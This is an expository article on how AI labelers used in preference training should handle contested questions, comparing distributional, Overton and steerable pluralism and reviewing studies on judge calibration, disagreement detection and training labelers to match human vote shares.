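# What AI labelers should aim for on contested questions: population frequencies, the range of reasonable views, or a specified perspective

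## What an AI labeler does and three targets it could be given

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it further on preferences. The model produces responses, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Each preference label used in this stage records which of two responses to a prompt is better, or by how much. People supplied these labels at first, but language models now supply many of them. A model in that role is an AI labeler, which many papers call a judge or an autorater.

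A labeler's job is clear when a response is simply right or wrong, as with a sum, but not when the question is contested. A contested question is one on which informed people disagree for reasons other than carelessness or ignorance of a settled fact, such as whether the law should permit assisted dying. Training still needs a label, so someone has to decide what the label should record. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can represent disagreement. It can reproduce how often each answer occurs in a population, present every reasonable answer, or answer faithfully from a perspective that someone names. These definitions were meant for models that answer questions, so they need some adapting for a model that grades answers. The choice among them affects what the graded model learns.

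### From a prompt to a trained model

In a hypothetical population, 70% favor legal assisted dying and 30% oppose it. A user asks a model whether assisted dying should be legal, and the model has three candidate responses. Response A argues for legalization, response B argues against it, and response C sets out both sides. If everyone ranks the responses by how close they are to their own view, supporters rank them A, C, B and opponents rank them B, C, A, so nobody ranks C first or last. If the whole population compared the responses two at a time, A would beat both B and C by 70 to 30, and C would beat B by the same margin.

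Developers use labels like these to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of about 0.85 means 70 to 30. No three scores quite fit the three results above. A gap of 0.85 between A and C and another between C and B add up to about 1.7 between A and B, which the formula turns into 84%, but the population's figure is 70%. The best compromise (the maximum-likelihood fit, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair) puts A ahead of C at 64%, C ahead of B at 64% and A ahead of B at 76%. So the reward model loses some accuracy even when the labels are perfect. Developers often lose much more information by keeping only the majority's choice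 for each pair. The labels then omit the 30% who disagreed, so A's lead looks the same as a unanimous one.

The last step trains the policy, the model that will talk to users. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward responses with high scores. Training favors A because it has the highest score, whether it led by 70 to 30 or by 100 to 0.

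A label can also be a score for a single response. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used one AI judge's annotations to train other judges, which were then used to train policies. The annotations were mostly scores because scoring takes less computation than comparing pairs. Some training algorithms sample a group of responses to each prompt, and comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judgments, while scoring each response takes only eight.

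### Why AI models do the labeling

The obvious reason to use an AI labeler is cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that one human preference sample costs about $1.30, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a range of $0.10 to $0.70 for each pair that its own small team annotated. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares people with a model directly on a related task, labeling TikTok comments for hate speech. People cost $416 for 5,000 comments, or about eight cents a label, while GPT-5.2 cost $28 for 25,974, or about a tenth of a cent a label. The ratio may be different for preference labels, since two long responses take more reading than a comment, but few developers will find the difference in cost small enough to make them hesitate.

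Human annotation is also slow. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than twenty annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At that rate, ten million pairs would take more than sixty years. The project used tens of millions of pairs. Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them, and an automatic process curated the rest.

The standard defense of AI labels is that they agree with human ones. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found agreement of up to 80%, but notes that this figure comes mostly from tasks on which a majority vote or a clear preference sums up the human judgments well. Agreement on those tasks doesn't test how a labeler handles questions on which people split, so a labeler can score highly and still have no sensible way of labeling them.

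### What happens to a split preference

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did test for it in *Diverging Preferences*. They first posted the study in October 2024 and used models from that period, so its percentages don't describe current labelers. It is still the clearest account of how the pipeline treats disagreement.

They used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. By that count, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. They then read samples of these pairs to find out why, and identified ten causes in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns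 do not add up to 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
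| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Most of these are not mistakes. A reader who wants 50 words on necklaces and one who wants 350 have both understood the task. No row in the list covers disagreement over a moral or political question as such, though the rows on refusals come closest. The study therefore bears on assisted dying only indirectly, through its findings about the machinery.

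Ordinary reward models did badly at identifying the pairs on which people had split. The authors trained some models on majority votes and some on every individual annotation, then checked whether a small gap between a pair's two scores marked a split. They measured this by AUROC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen split pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two large public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40. For one model, trained to predict helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer2, the average gap was 1.57 on pairs where people agreed on a winner, 0.86 where they agreed on a tie, 1.22 where they diverged, and 1.34 where they diverged and both sides felt strongly.

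Training on every annotation instead of the majority vote did not help, which is a little surprising because those data include the minority's judgments. This is probably partly because the gap between two scores shrinks both when nearly everyone is indifferent and when two groups have strong, opposing preferences. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean and a variance, and the difference between two such rewards determines how likely each verdict is. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Another version predicts the spread of ratings from one to five. Both detected disagreement better than chance, but only weakly. The first reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and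 the second reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

AI labelers had a similar fault. Using the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, the labeler named a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2 it was somewhat more cautious about diverging pairs, naming a winner in 57.3% of them, compared with 64.6% of pairs where people agreed on a winner and 51.9% of pairs where they agreed on a tie. But where annotators had split most sharply, it named a winner in 65.0% of pairs.

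The labeler's choices were also systematic. When people were split between a response that complied with a questionable request and one that refused, the labeler chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer who trains on such labels gets a model with a refusal policy that nobody chose.

### Three definitions of pluralism

A labeler that names a winner on every pair is at least easy to specify. Any alternative needs a definition, and Sorensen and colleagues offer three. In their notation, $\mathcal{M}$ is a model, $x$ is a query and $y$ is an answer.

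Distributional pluralism concerns frequency. A model has it, with respect to a population $G$, when it is as likely to give the answer $y$ as that population is. In the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) write the condition as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $P_M$ is the model's distribution of answers, $P_H$ the human one, and $g$ the group of people in question. Asked about assisted dying over and over, such a model would come out in favor seven times in ten.

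Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, political science's term for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. The window for a query $x$ is the set of all reasonable answers, $W(x) = \{y \in \mathcal{Y} \mid (x, y) \in \mathcal{R}\}$, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reasonable query-answer pairs. A model is Overton-pluralistic if $\mathcal{M}(x) = W(x)$, meaning it gives the whole window and nothing outside it. A single response can do this by combining the answers, as response C does.

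In steerable pluralism, the model takes both the query $x$ and an attribute $a$ from a set $A$ of perspectives, such as a school of thought, a culture, or a particular value. Its answer $\mathcal{M}(x, a)$ is consistent with $a$ or follows from it. If asked to speak for a tradition that considers all deliberate killing wrong, the model argues against legalization, no matter how few people in the population belong to that tradition.

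Each definition leaves a decision to whoever applies it. Distributional pluralism requires choosing a population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask which one that would be for a general assistant like ChatGPT. It also reproduces harmful opinions at whatever rate people hold them. Overton pluralism requires deciding which views count as reasonable, and setting the range too wide produces false balance. Steerable pluralism requires deciding which perspectives are admissible, and a broad label such as a nationality can encourage stereotyping. A broad label may also leave the answer open, since the people it covers disagree.

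Wu and Bodhwani argue that each of the three claims is incomplete until it names the people whose judgments define success. In their hypothetical example, two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities matches the overall population exactly, at 0.5, but is wrong by 0.6 about each group.

### The same definitions for a model that labels

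A labeler's query is a prompt with two responses, rather than a question from a user, and its answer is a verdict that the left response is better, the right response is better, or the two tie. Let $L$ be the labeler, $q$ the prompt with its two responses, and $z$ the verdict. The three definitions then carry over as follows.

| Target | What the label is | Condition | Label for A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
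| Distributional | A probability for each verdict | $P_L(z \mid q) \approx P_G(z \mid q)$ | 0.70 for A, 0.30 for C |
| Overton | The set of defensible verdicts | $L(q) = W(q)$ | {A is better, C is better} |
| Steerable | A verdict conditional on a perspective | $L(q, a)$ follows from $a$ | A for a supporter, C for an opponent |

The distributional label is a soft label, which stores the shares instead of a single winner. A labeler could also give one verdict at a time and name A in 70% of repeated runs. Some writing on AI labelers assumes this target. For example, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) gives human labels one probability, $g$, and AI labels another, $\tilde{g}$, and treats any difference between them as bias. By that standard, a labeler that prefers A to C with probability 0.95 is biased even though it sides with the majority. The standard is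 reasonable if the labeler is meant to stand in for a population, but a labeler with another aim would count as biased even when it worked as intended.

The Overton label lists verdicts without weights, so it holds less information than the shares but is more stable. If opposition to assisted dying fell from 30% to 10%, and nothing else about the rankings changed, the distributional label would move to 90/10. The Overton set would stay the same as long as 10% still counted as a significant part of the population, and would lose a verdict once it didn't. Sorensen and colleagues note that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict, as they do in this example. They also remark that the Overton definition needs long answers, with room for several views. A label that names one winner has no such room, so a developer has two options. The label can become a response set that lists every verdict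 a rater considers defensible, or it can stay a single verdict and reward whichever response covers more of the window, in which case C beats A outright.

The steerable label for an opponent of assisted dying is "C is better" because opponents do not much like C but like A even less. The label records only that comparison, so it does not show that opponents support even-handed answers. The specified perspective could also be about answers rather than assisted dying, such as that of an editor who thinks an assistant should not take sides. That perspective also yields C, but because C is even-handed.

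### Pluralism in the label and pluralism in the response

Overton pluralism has the two forms described above, one in which the label contains the disagreement and one in which the response does. The same distinction applies to all three targets, and it is easy to miss. People hold opinions about assisted dying, but the labeler judges responses to questions about it. A labeler can judge pluralistically and still train a policy that isn't pluralistic, or the reverse.

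Even if a labeler exactly reproduces the population's 70/30 split on every pair, the reward model turns its labels into scores, and A gets the highest. A policy that maximizes its score will then argue for legalization every time. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from, so in practice the other responses may still appear at some rate, but only a particular setting of that penalty would make the rate 30%. The reward model gives each response a fixed score, and these scores don't specify how often the policy should voice each opinion across many responses.

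The reverse case appears in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who had an AI labeler score responses to underspecified prompts. Responses that covered several readings of the prompt averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94. The labeler therefore favored Overton-style responses, although reasonable developers differ on whether a model should answer broadly or ask first.

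Radharapu and colleagues compared how pluralistic the same models are when answering questions and when judging answers. They collected questions without a consensus answer from ten datasets, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste, and gave them to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two versions of Llama 3.1. The models could answer by agreeing, disagreeing or calling the matter debatable. They also judged pairs of short arguments for the two stances, and could declare a tie. Every model was markedly less neutral when judging pairs than when answering. When the models scored each argument separately, the results were more mixed, and ties became more common on some categories.

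These are older models, and a tie is not obviously the right verdict on two essays, since one may be better written. The paper reports that judges gave weight to reasoning and presentation. Still, the experiment gives developers reason to doubt that a model that gives balanced answers will also be a balanced labeler.

The running example hides one more gap of this kind, because it assumes that people prefer whichever response agrees with them most. Suppose instead that half of the supporters would rather have an assistant that sets out both sides, and rank the responses C, A, B. Opinion on assisted dying is still 70 to 30, but A now loses to C by 35 to 65, because only the other half of the supporters prefer A to C. A distributional labeler that tracks this population as faithfully as before would train a policy to give response C.

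## How far AI labelers are from human opinion frequencies

A labeler with a distributional target has to get the shares right. On assisted dying, it should label A against C as 70/30, not 95/5 or 50/50. Tested labelers do this badly on the items that divide people most, although they can partly detect which items those are. The apparent size of the error depends on the measure and on how researchers get a distribution out of the model.

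### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure is total variation, which adds up the differences between two distributions and halves the sum:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

Total variation is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into another. If a labeler gives A 95% and the population gives it 70%, the total variation is 0.25.

The Jensen–Shannon measure compares each distribution with $M$, the average of the two:

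$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}KL(P\|M) + \frac{1}{2}KL(Q\|M), \qquad KL(P\|M) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{M(y)}$$

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. With base-2 logarithms, the 95/5 label has a divergence of 0.085 and a distance of 0.29. With natural logarithms, the distance is 0.24. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state which quantity they report and which base they use.

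Both measures can be small even when a labeler has omitted a view. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, the shares of people choosing three answers are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and a model predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0.0). The total variation is only 0.1, even though the model assigns zero probability to an answer that one person in ten chose. A prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has the same total variation but keeps all three answers. The Jensen–Shannon distance separates these two predictions better, at 0.24 against 0.10 in base 2, because it is more sensitive to a small probability falling to zero. Still, no single number shows which view is missing, so the survey recommends checking low-frequency answers separately. The omission matters for training because reweighting the answers in a label can't restore a missing one.

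An accurate total can also hide errors about the groups within a population, because many different sets of group opinions average to the same total. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a model that swaps two groups' opinions. A developer can catch such errors only if the data record each person's group and include enough people from each group.

Variance correlation measures whether a labeler expects disagreement where people actually disagree. It is the correlation, across many items, between the variance in human answers and the variance the labeler predicts. If a share $p$ of people choose one of two options, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even split, 0.21 for 70/30 and zero for unanimity. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, also use the average distance between the human and predicted shares,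 and explain why they need both measures. Suppose 40% of people choose an option on one item and 50% on another, and the model predicts 10% and 20%. The correlation is perfect even though the model expects far too little disagreement. Variance also ignores direction, so a labeler that thought 70% of people opposed assisted dying would score the same as one that thought 70% supported it.

The human shares are only estimates, and in most preference datasets they come from a handful of people per item. If five people are picked at random from a population that splits 70/30, their split will differ from 70/30 by 0.17 on average, so even a labeler that correctly gave 70/30 would appear to be off by that much. Distances from such small panels are more useful for comparing labelers than for judging how accurate any one of them is.

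### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, each time it generates text. A researcher can ask the model which response is better and read the probabilities of "A" and "C" at the point where it gives its verdict. Researchers can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and count the verdicts, or ask the model directly what percentage of people would choose A.

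If the model gives its verdict straight away, the share of each verdict across repeated samples should roughly match the token probabilities, but the settings can make the two differ. Temperature controls how random the output is, and a temperature of 0.7 sharpens a 70/30 distribution to 77/23. Ten samples can only give shares in tenths. The order in which the two responses appear can also change the result. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to report all of these choices.

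Token probabilities and repeated verdicts reflect how strongly the model favors one response, while a stated percentage is a forecast about people. A model could consistently put 99% of its probability on A, choose A in ten samples out of ten, and estimate that 70% of people prefer A. Similarly, someone who strongly supports legalization can know from polls that many people don't. So a labeler's confidence in its own verdict is a poor guide to how many people agree with it, even when the labeler could estimate that share accurately.

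### Percentages against repeated verdicts

Ni and colleagues compared stated percentages with repeated verdicts. They tested 60 setups, combining three kinds of reasoning, two ways of expressing the distribution, prompts with and without examples, and models of five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They ran these on five datasets. One contains preferences between chatbot responses from HelpSteer2, which Zhang and colleagues also used. Another concerns hate speech, and the other three concern whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. From each dataset they took 1,000 random items and 200 high-disagreement items, on which at least two annotators dissented and the minority's share was between a third and a half. The prompts included the original annotation guidelines and an instruction to consider why people might disagree.

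On the high-disagreement items, stated percentages were closer to the human shares than repeated verdicts were in 98.3% of 120 comparisons. These comparisons excluded the largest model because it was too expensive to sample. On random items, stated percentages were closer to the human shares in 92.5% of comparisons and did better on variance correlation in 95%.

The prompt for the repeated verdicts asked for the most likely human label, which makes this result less surprising. A model that knew the population split 70/30 would correctly answer A all ten times, giving a 100/0 split. The experiment gives developers a good reason not to build soft labels this way, but it doesn't test what happens when a model samples its own opinion or answers each time as a different randomly chosen person. As the prompt would suggest, repeated verdicts were better at predicting the majority's label, where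 percentages won only 28% of comparisons.

The study mainly examined the effect of reasoning. It used chat models trained on human preferences, which either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. It compared them with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which were built on the same base models and rewarded in training for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. On high-disagreement items, the reasoning models beat their chat counterparts in only 18% of comparisons, while prompting the chat models to reason step by step improved their results in 70%. Forcing the reasoning models to think longer rarely helped. On random items, the reasoning models won 62% of comparisons on distance and 40% on variance correlation.

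The 18% figure should be read alongside the distances themselves. The table gives the average distance over the five sizes for high-disagreement items, using stated percentages and no examples in the prompt. Lower distances are better.

| Dataset | Chat model, direct | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
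| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

On all five datasets, the reasoning models did worse than chat models that reasoned step by step, but on four they did better than chat models that answered directly. With examples in the prompt, the reasoning models came last on four of the five. So the evidence against them comes largely from comparing them with chat models that also reason.

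All fifteen averages are poor in absolute terms. The minority's share on these items is always between a third and a half, so a labeler that always answered "50%" would be wrong by at most 0.17, and every average is higher than that. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of these items would probably look less evenly split with more annotators, and a constant answer would do badly on ordinary items. But the models do not do well on ordinary items either. On random chatbot preferences, their variance correlation averaged between 0.14 and 0.18 without examples, so their predictions explain at most about 3% of the variation in human disagreement. For hate speech, the correlation was about 0.37.

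More capable models alone may not fix this. Performance at predicting the majority's label rose with model size in 87% of settings, but performance at matching the human shares on high-disagreement items rose in only 57%. Adding five examples to the prompt usually helped with hate speech, but it increased the distance in every comparison on chatbot preferences. Ni and colleagues also trained two small text models on thousands of human shares. On high-disagreement chatbot preferences, one of them had a distance of 0.094, lower than that of every large model. But its variance correlation on randomly sampled chatbot preferences was only 0.003, so it had probably learned to guess near the middle.

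To find out why the reasoning models struggled, the authors read 40 hate-speech and emotion items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the guidelines, as if all annotators would apply them the same way, while V3's took account of people with different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer could plausibly cause this, but 40 items from one pair of models are weak evidence for that explanation.

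In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues reported that post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had moved models away from the distributions of people's answers in surveys. The comparison between reasoning and chat models is probably the nearest recent equivalent, and it suggests that the kind of post-training matters. But both models in each pair had gone through post-training, so the comparison can't show whether newer models still match surveys less well than their base models do. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and later reasoning models may behave differently.

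### Reasoning that narrows a labeler's spread

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion about step-by-step reasoning. They had GPT-4o and three smaller models judge responses, either immediately or after writing a short explanation, and read the token probabilities of each possible verdict. When GPT-4o scored single responses from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known winner, writing an explanation first reduced the standard deviation of its scores from about 0.8 points to 0.3. When it chose between two responses, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Explanations also reduced the spread in every setting for Llama 3.1 8B, the only other model for which they report it.

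Before a model writes an explanation, it could write several different ones, and some would lead to a different verdict. Once it has written one, the verdict follows from that text, and the token probabilities no longer reflect the other possible explanations. This loss also made the labelers less accurate. When Wang and colleagues used the average of the score distribution instead of the most likely score, judging without an explanation was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases.

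The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different quantities. Suppose a model reasons about who supports and who opposes assisted dying, then predicts that 70% of people would prefer A. It may put nearly all its probability on the token "70". That token distribution is narrow, but the forecast still accounts for the other 30%. If the model's reasoning instead ends in "A is better", nearly all the probability goes to A, and a label taken from that distribution leaves out the 30%. Reasoning can therefore improve a model's stated forecasts while making its distribution of verdicts worse.

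The tests also differ. Wang and colleagues mostly measured whether a labeler picked the right winner, and on the MT-Bench dataset they measured accuracy only on pairs where the human judges were unanimous. Those results provide little evidence of how well a labeler matches the share of people who prefer each response. A closer test averaged all the human judgments on MT-Bench and calculated the squared error of GPT-4o's choices between two responses. The error was lowest without an explanation. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer who wants soft labels from a chat model should let it reason and then ask for a percentage or, if they have to use token probabilities, read them before the model explains itself.

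### Labelers that agree with one another

Combining several labelers may not correct the faults of any one model. If the models' errors were independent, their average should move toward the human view, and agreement among them would be a sign of accuracy. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 labelers on answers to questions in Indian languages and found that agreement among labelers is weak evidence of agreement with people.

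The clearest results come from five of the 42 AI labelers, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. They scored 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. Three people had independently rated each answer. The table shows the average correlation between two labelers, between a labeler and a person, and between two people.

| Rubric | Two labelers | Labeler and person | Two people | Labeler–person as share of person–person |
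|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |

Of the three rubrics, only task quality is checkable, since it measures whether the answer met verifiable requirements. The study classifies the other two as subjective. On those two, the AI labelers agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but the AI labelers agreed much less with people.

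A correlation bears on the distributional target, though it doesn't measure frequencies directly. If a labeler's ratings were like those of one more person from the population, its agreement with people would be 100% of the human level. A labeler that returned the population's average rating should do better, because averages are less noisy than individuals. If people's departures from the average are independent, that labeler's correlation with one person would be $\sqrt{0.357}$, or about 0.60, on linguistic acceptability. The actual correlation was 0.207.

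Mukherjee and colleagues express the same gap as an angle, $\theta = \arccos|r|$, where $r$ is the correlation, so 0° means perfect correlation and 90° means none. For a fair comparison, they held out one person and compared both that person and the labeler with the average of the other two people. On linguistic acceptability, the labelers were at 75.4° and the held-out person at 64.4°. Averaging all five labelers reduced their angle to 67.6°, and they estimate that adding more labelers of this kind could reduce it only to 66.5°. On hallucinations, the estimated limit is 64.6°, compared with 63.8° for the person. Averaging therefore closes most of the gap, but on these two tasks even a large panel of such labelers would not quite match one ordinary rater. On task quality, two labelers were enough to match one.

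The labelers' agreement with people was even lower on a second dataset of medical advice in three languages, where they also chose the better of two answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.445 between labelers and 0.128 between labelers and people. This task is closer to preference labeling, but the data do not identify individual annotators, so nobody can calculate how well people agreed with each other. Low agreement among people could explain part of the difference.

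These results cover a small part of what labelers do, since labelers also judge fluency and factual errors, which are not moral or political questions. The gap also varied a great deal by language, and in Telugu the labelers agreed with people almost as much as with one another. Still, the study shows that a developer can't treat a panel's consensus as a population's opinion without checking it against some human ratings.

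### Models that disagree where people do

More encouraging evidence suggests that models at least divide over the same items as people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three law-trained annotators answer fourteen questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions, such as whether the reasoning leaned toward natural law or legal positivism. They gave the same questions to recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models agreed most with the annotators on the same five questions where the annotators agreed most with each other.

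Human disagreement by itself explains part of that pattern. When three people split two to one, a single answer can match at most two of them, so a labeler's agreement with people has to fall where people disagree. A better test is whether the models also disagree more with one another in those cases, since human disagreement doesn't mathematically force them to.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares disagreement among models with disagreement among human coders. It uses classification tasks from 14 published political science studies, such as deciding whether a text contains negative campaigning, with 100 texts for each. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labeled the texts from the same written instructions as three human coders, who were the authors themselves. If a share $p_i$ of the models answers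 yes on text $i$, their disagreement is $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which ranges from zero when they all agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies where people agreed more, the models' average disagreement was 0.075 on texts that the coders labeled unanimously and 0.250 on texts that split them. In the other seven, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

The models were also about as close to the coders as the coders were to one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the coders averaged 0.61 in the more reliable studies, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the less reliable studies, the coders averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. These results are much better than the 58% and 66% on the Indian-language rubrics. The models were mostly newer, and the texts and languages were different, but the task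 probably matters too. The coders were applying a written rule, and much of their disagreement came from gaps in it. Agreement among the coders in one study rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 after the instructions were clarified, but clearer instructions would not settle a contested question such as whether assisted dying should be legal.

Even on these tasks, the split among models is not a good estimate of the split among people. A disagreement score of 0.25 corresponds to roughly two dissenters among thirteen models, whereas one of the three human coders dissented on a split text. Three coders are too few to show exactly how much more divided people are, but the models seem closer to unanimity. Nakamura and colleagues propose using disagreement among models to choose which texts people should review. A developer could do the same with preference labels by sending the pairs that divide the models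 to human annotators and calculating the shares from their answers.

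## Training a labeler to match a population

A developer who has human votes can train a labeler to predict them. On assisted dying, each voter picks A or C, and the labeler should learn to report the share who pick A, which is 0.70. Existing methods bring labels closer to the votes, but most published tests use votes on subjects very different from assisted dying, and in one prominent study the votes came from another model.

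### From votes to a probability

The developer starts with a set of items, each a prompt with two responses, and asks members of the population which response they prefer. With money for 50,000 votes, the developer could ask ten people about each of 5,000 items or one person about each of 50,000. Ten votes give a rough estimate of the share of the population that prefers each response, while a single vote shows only one person's preference.

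The developer next chooses a loss, which is a penalty based on how the labeler's probability for an item compares with the votes. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. The developer then tests the labeler on new items, preferably with many votes each. The items need to be new because a model can do well on its training items just by memorizing the votes.

The loss determines whether the labeler learns the population's share or only its majority. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer A to C and the labeler reports $q$. Write a vote as $y = 1$ for A and $y = 0$ for C. The Brier score charges the labeler $(q-y)^2$ for each vote, so its average penalty over the population is

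$$E[(q-y)^2] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the term before it is zero only when $q = p$, so the average loss is lowest when the report matches the population frequency. If 70% prefer A, the average loss is 0.21 for a report of 0.70, 0.25 for 0.50, and 0.30 for 1.00. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The derivation uses one vote at a time, so single yes/no votes are enough in principle to train the labeler.

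Many natural penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance $|q-y|$, its average on this item would be $0.7 - 0.4q$, which falls until $q$ reaches 1, so training would produce a labeler that reports 100/0. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the labeler gave to the actual vote, is proper. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score, since a report of 100/0 receives an infinite penalty at the first dissenting vote.

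One vote isn't enough to estimate the share on its own item, so the labeler has to learn from similar items. If a thousand comparisons resemble A against C and 700 of the votes go to the response like A, the best report for that kind of item is 0.70. But a large model trained repeatedly on the same votes could memorize them and report 0 or 1 on every item.

Pooling produces errors when the labeler can't tell two kinds of item apart. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, and raters split 100/0 on one and 40/60 on the other. The labeler's best report is 70/30 for both. This is calibrated, because the first answer gets 70% of the votes across all the items, but it is wrong for each kind. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) uses a small regression on existing human labels to separate a labeler's ignorance from real disagreement among raters. On ChaosNLI, a dataset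 about whether one sentence follows from another, the estimate of ignorance was better than total uncertainty for deciding where to buy more human labels, but no better than a rule based on counts.

### Ten votes on a few items or one vote on many

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of allocating 50,000 votes. They used supervised fine-tuning with ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts, to teach the labeler to write the observed share as text. They used reinforcement learning with one vote on each of 50,000 prompts. The labeler wrote a probability $q$ and received a reward of $1-(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is the vote, or zero if its output contained no readable number. A second version of the reward used the logarithmic score with a capped penalty.

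The table gives the mean squared error of labelers built on two small open models, measured on 1,000 new items with ten votes each. The supervised results are for the versions without written reasoning.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| Untrained, stated confidence after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| Token probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
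| Ten votes per prompt, supervised | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| One vote per prompt, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| One vote per prompt, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Training on single votes with the Brier reward did best on both models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the tenfold increase in the number of prompts. That is plausible, but the two arms also used different training algorithms. Supervised fine-tuning treats the share as text, so when the target is "0.7" the model gets no more credit for "0.6" than for "0.1", whereas the Brier reward gives more credit to the nearer number. The experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of having more prompts.

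The remaining error is large. The mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of 28 percentage points. Chance variation in panels of ten voters can account for at most 0.025 of that squared error, so the labeler would still typically miss the true share by about 23 points or more. Training made the labeler much less sensitive to the order of the two responses. With the Brier reward, Gemma gave the same verdict after a swap in 89% of cases, up from 80% with untrained token probabilities, and Qwen did so in 90%, up from 65%.

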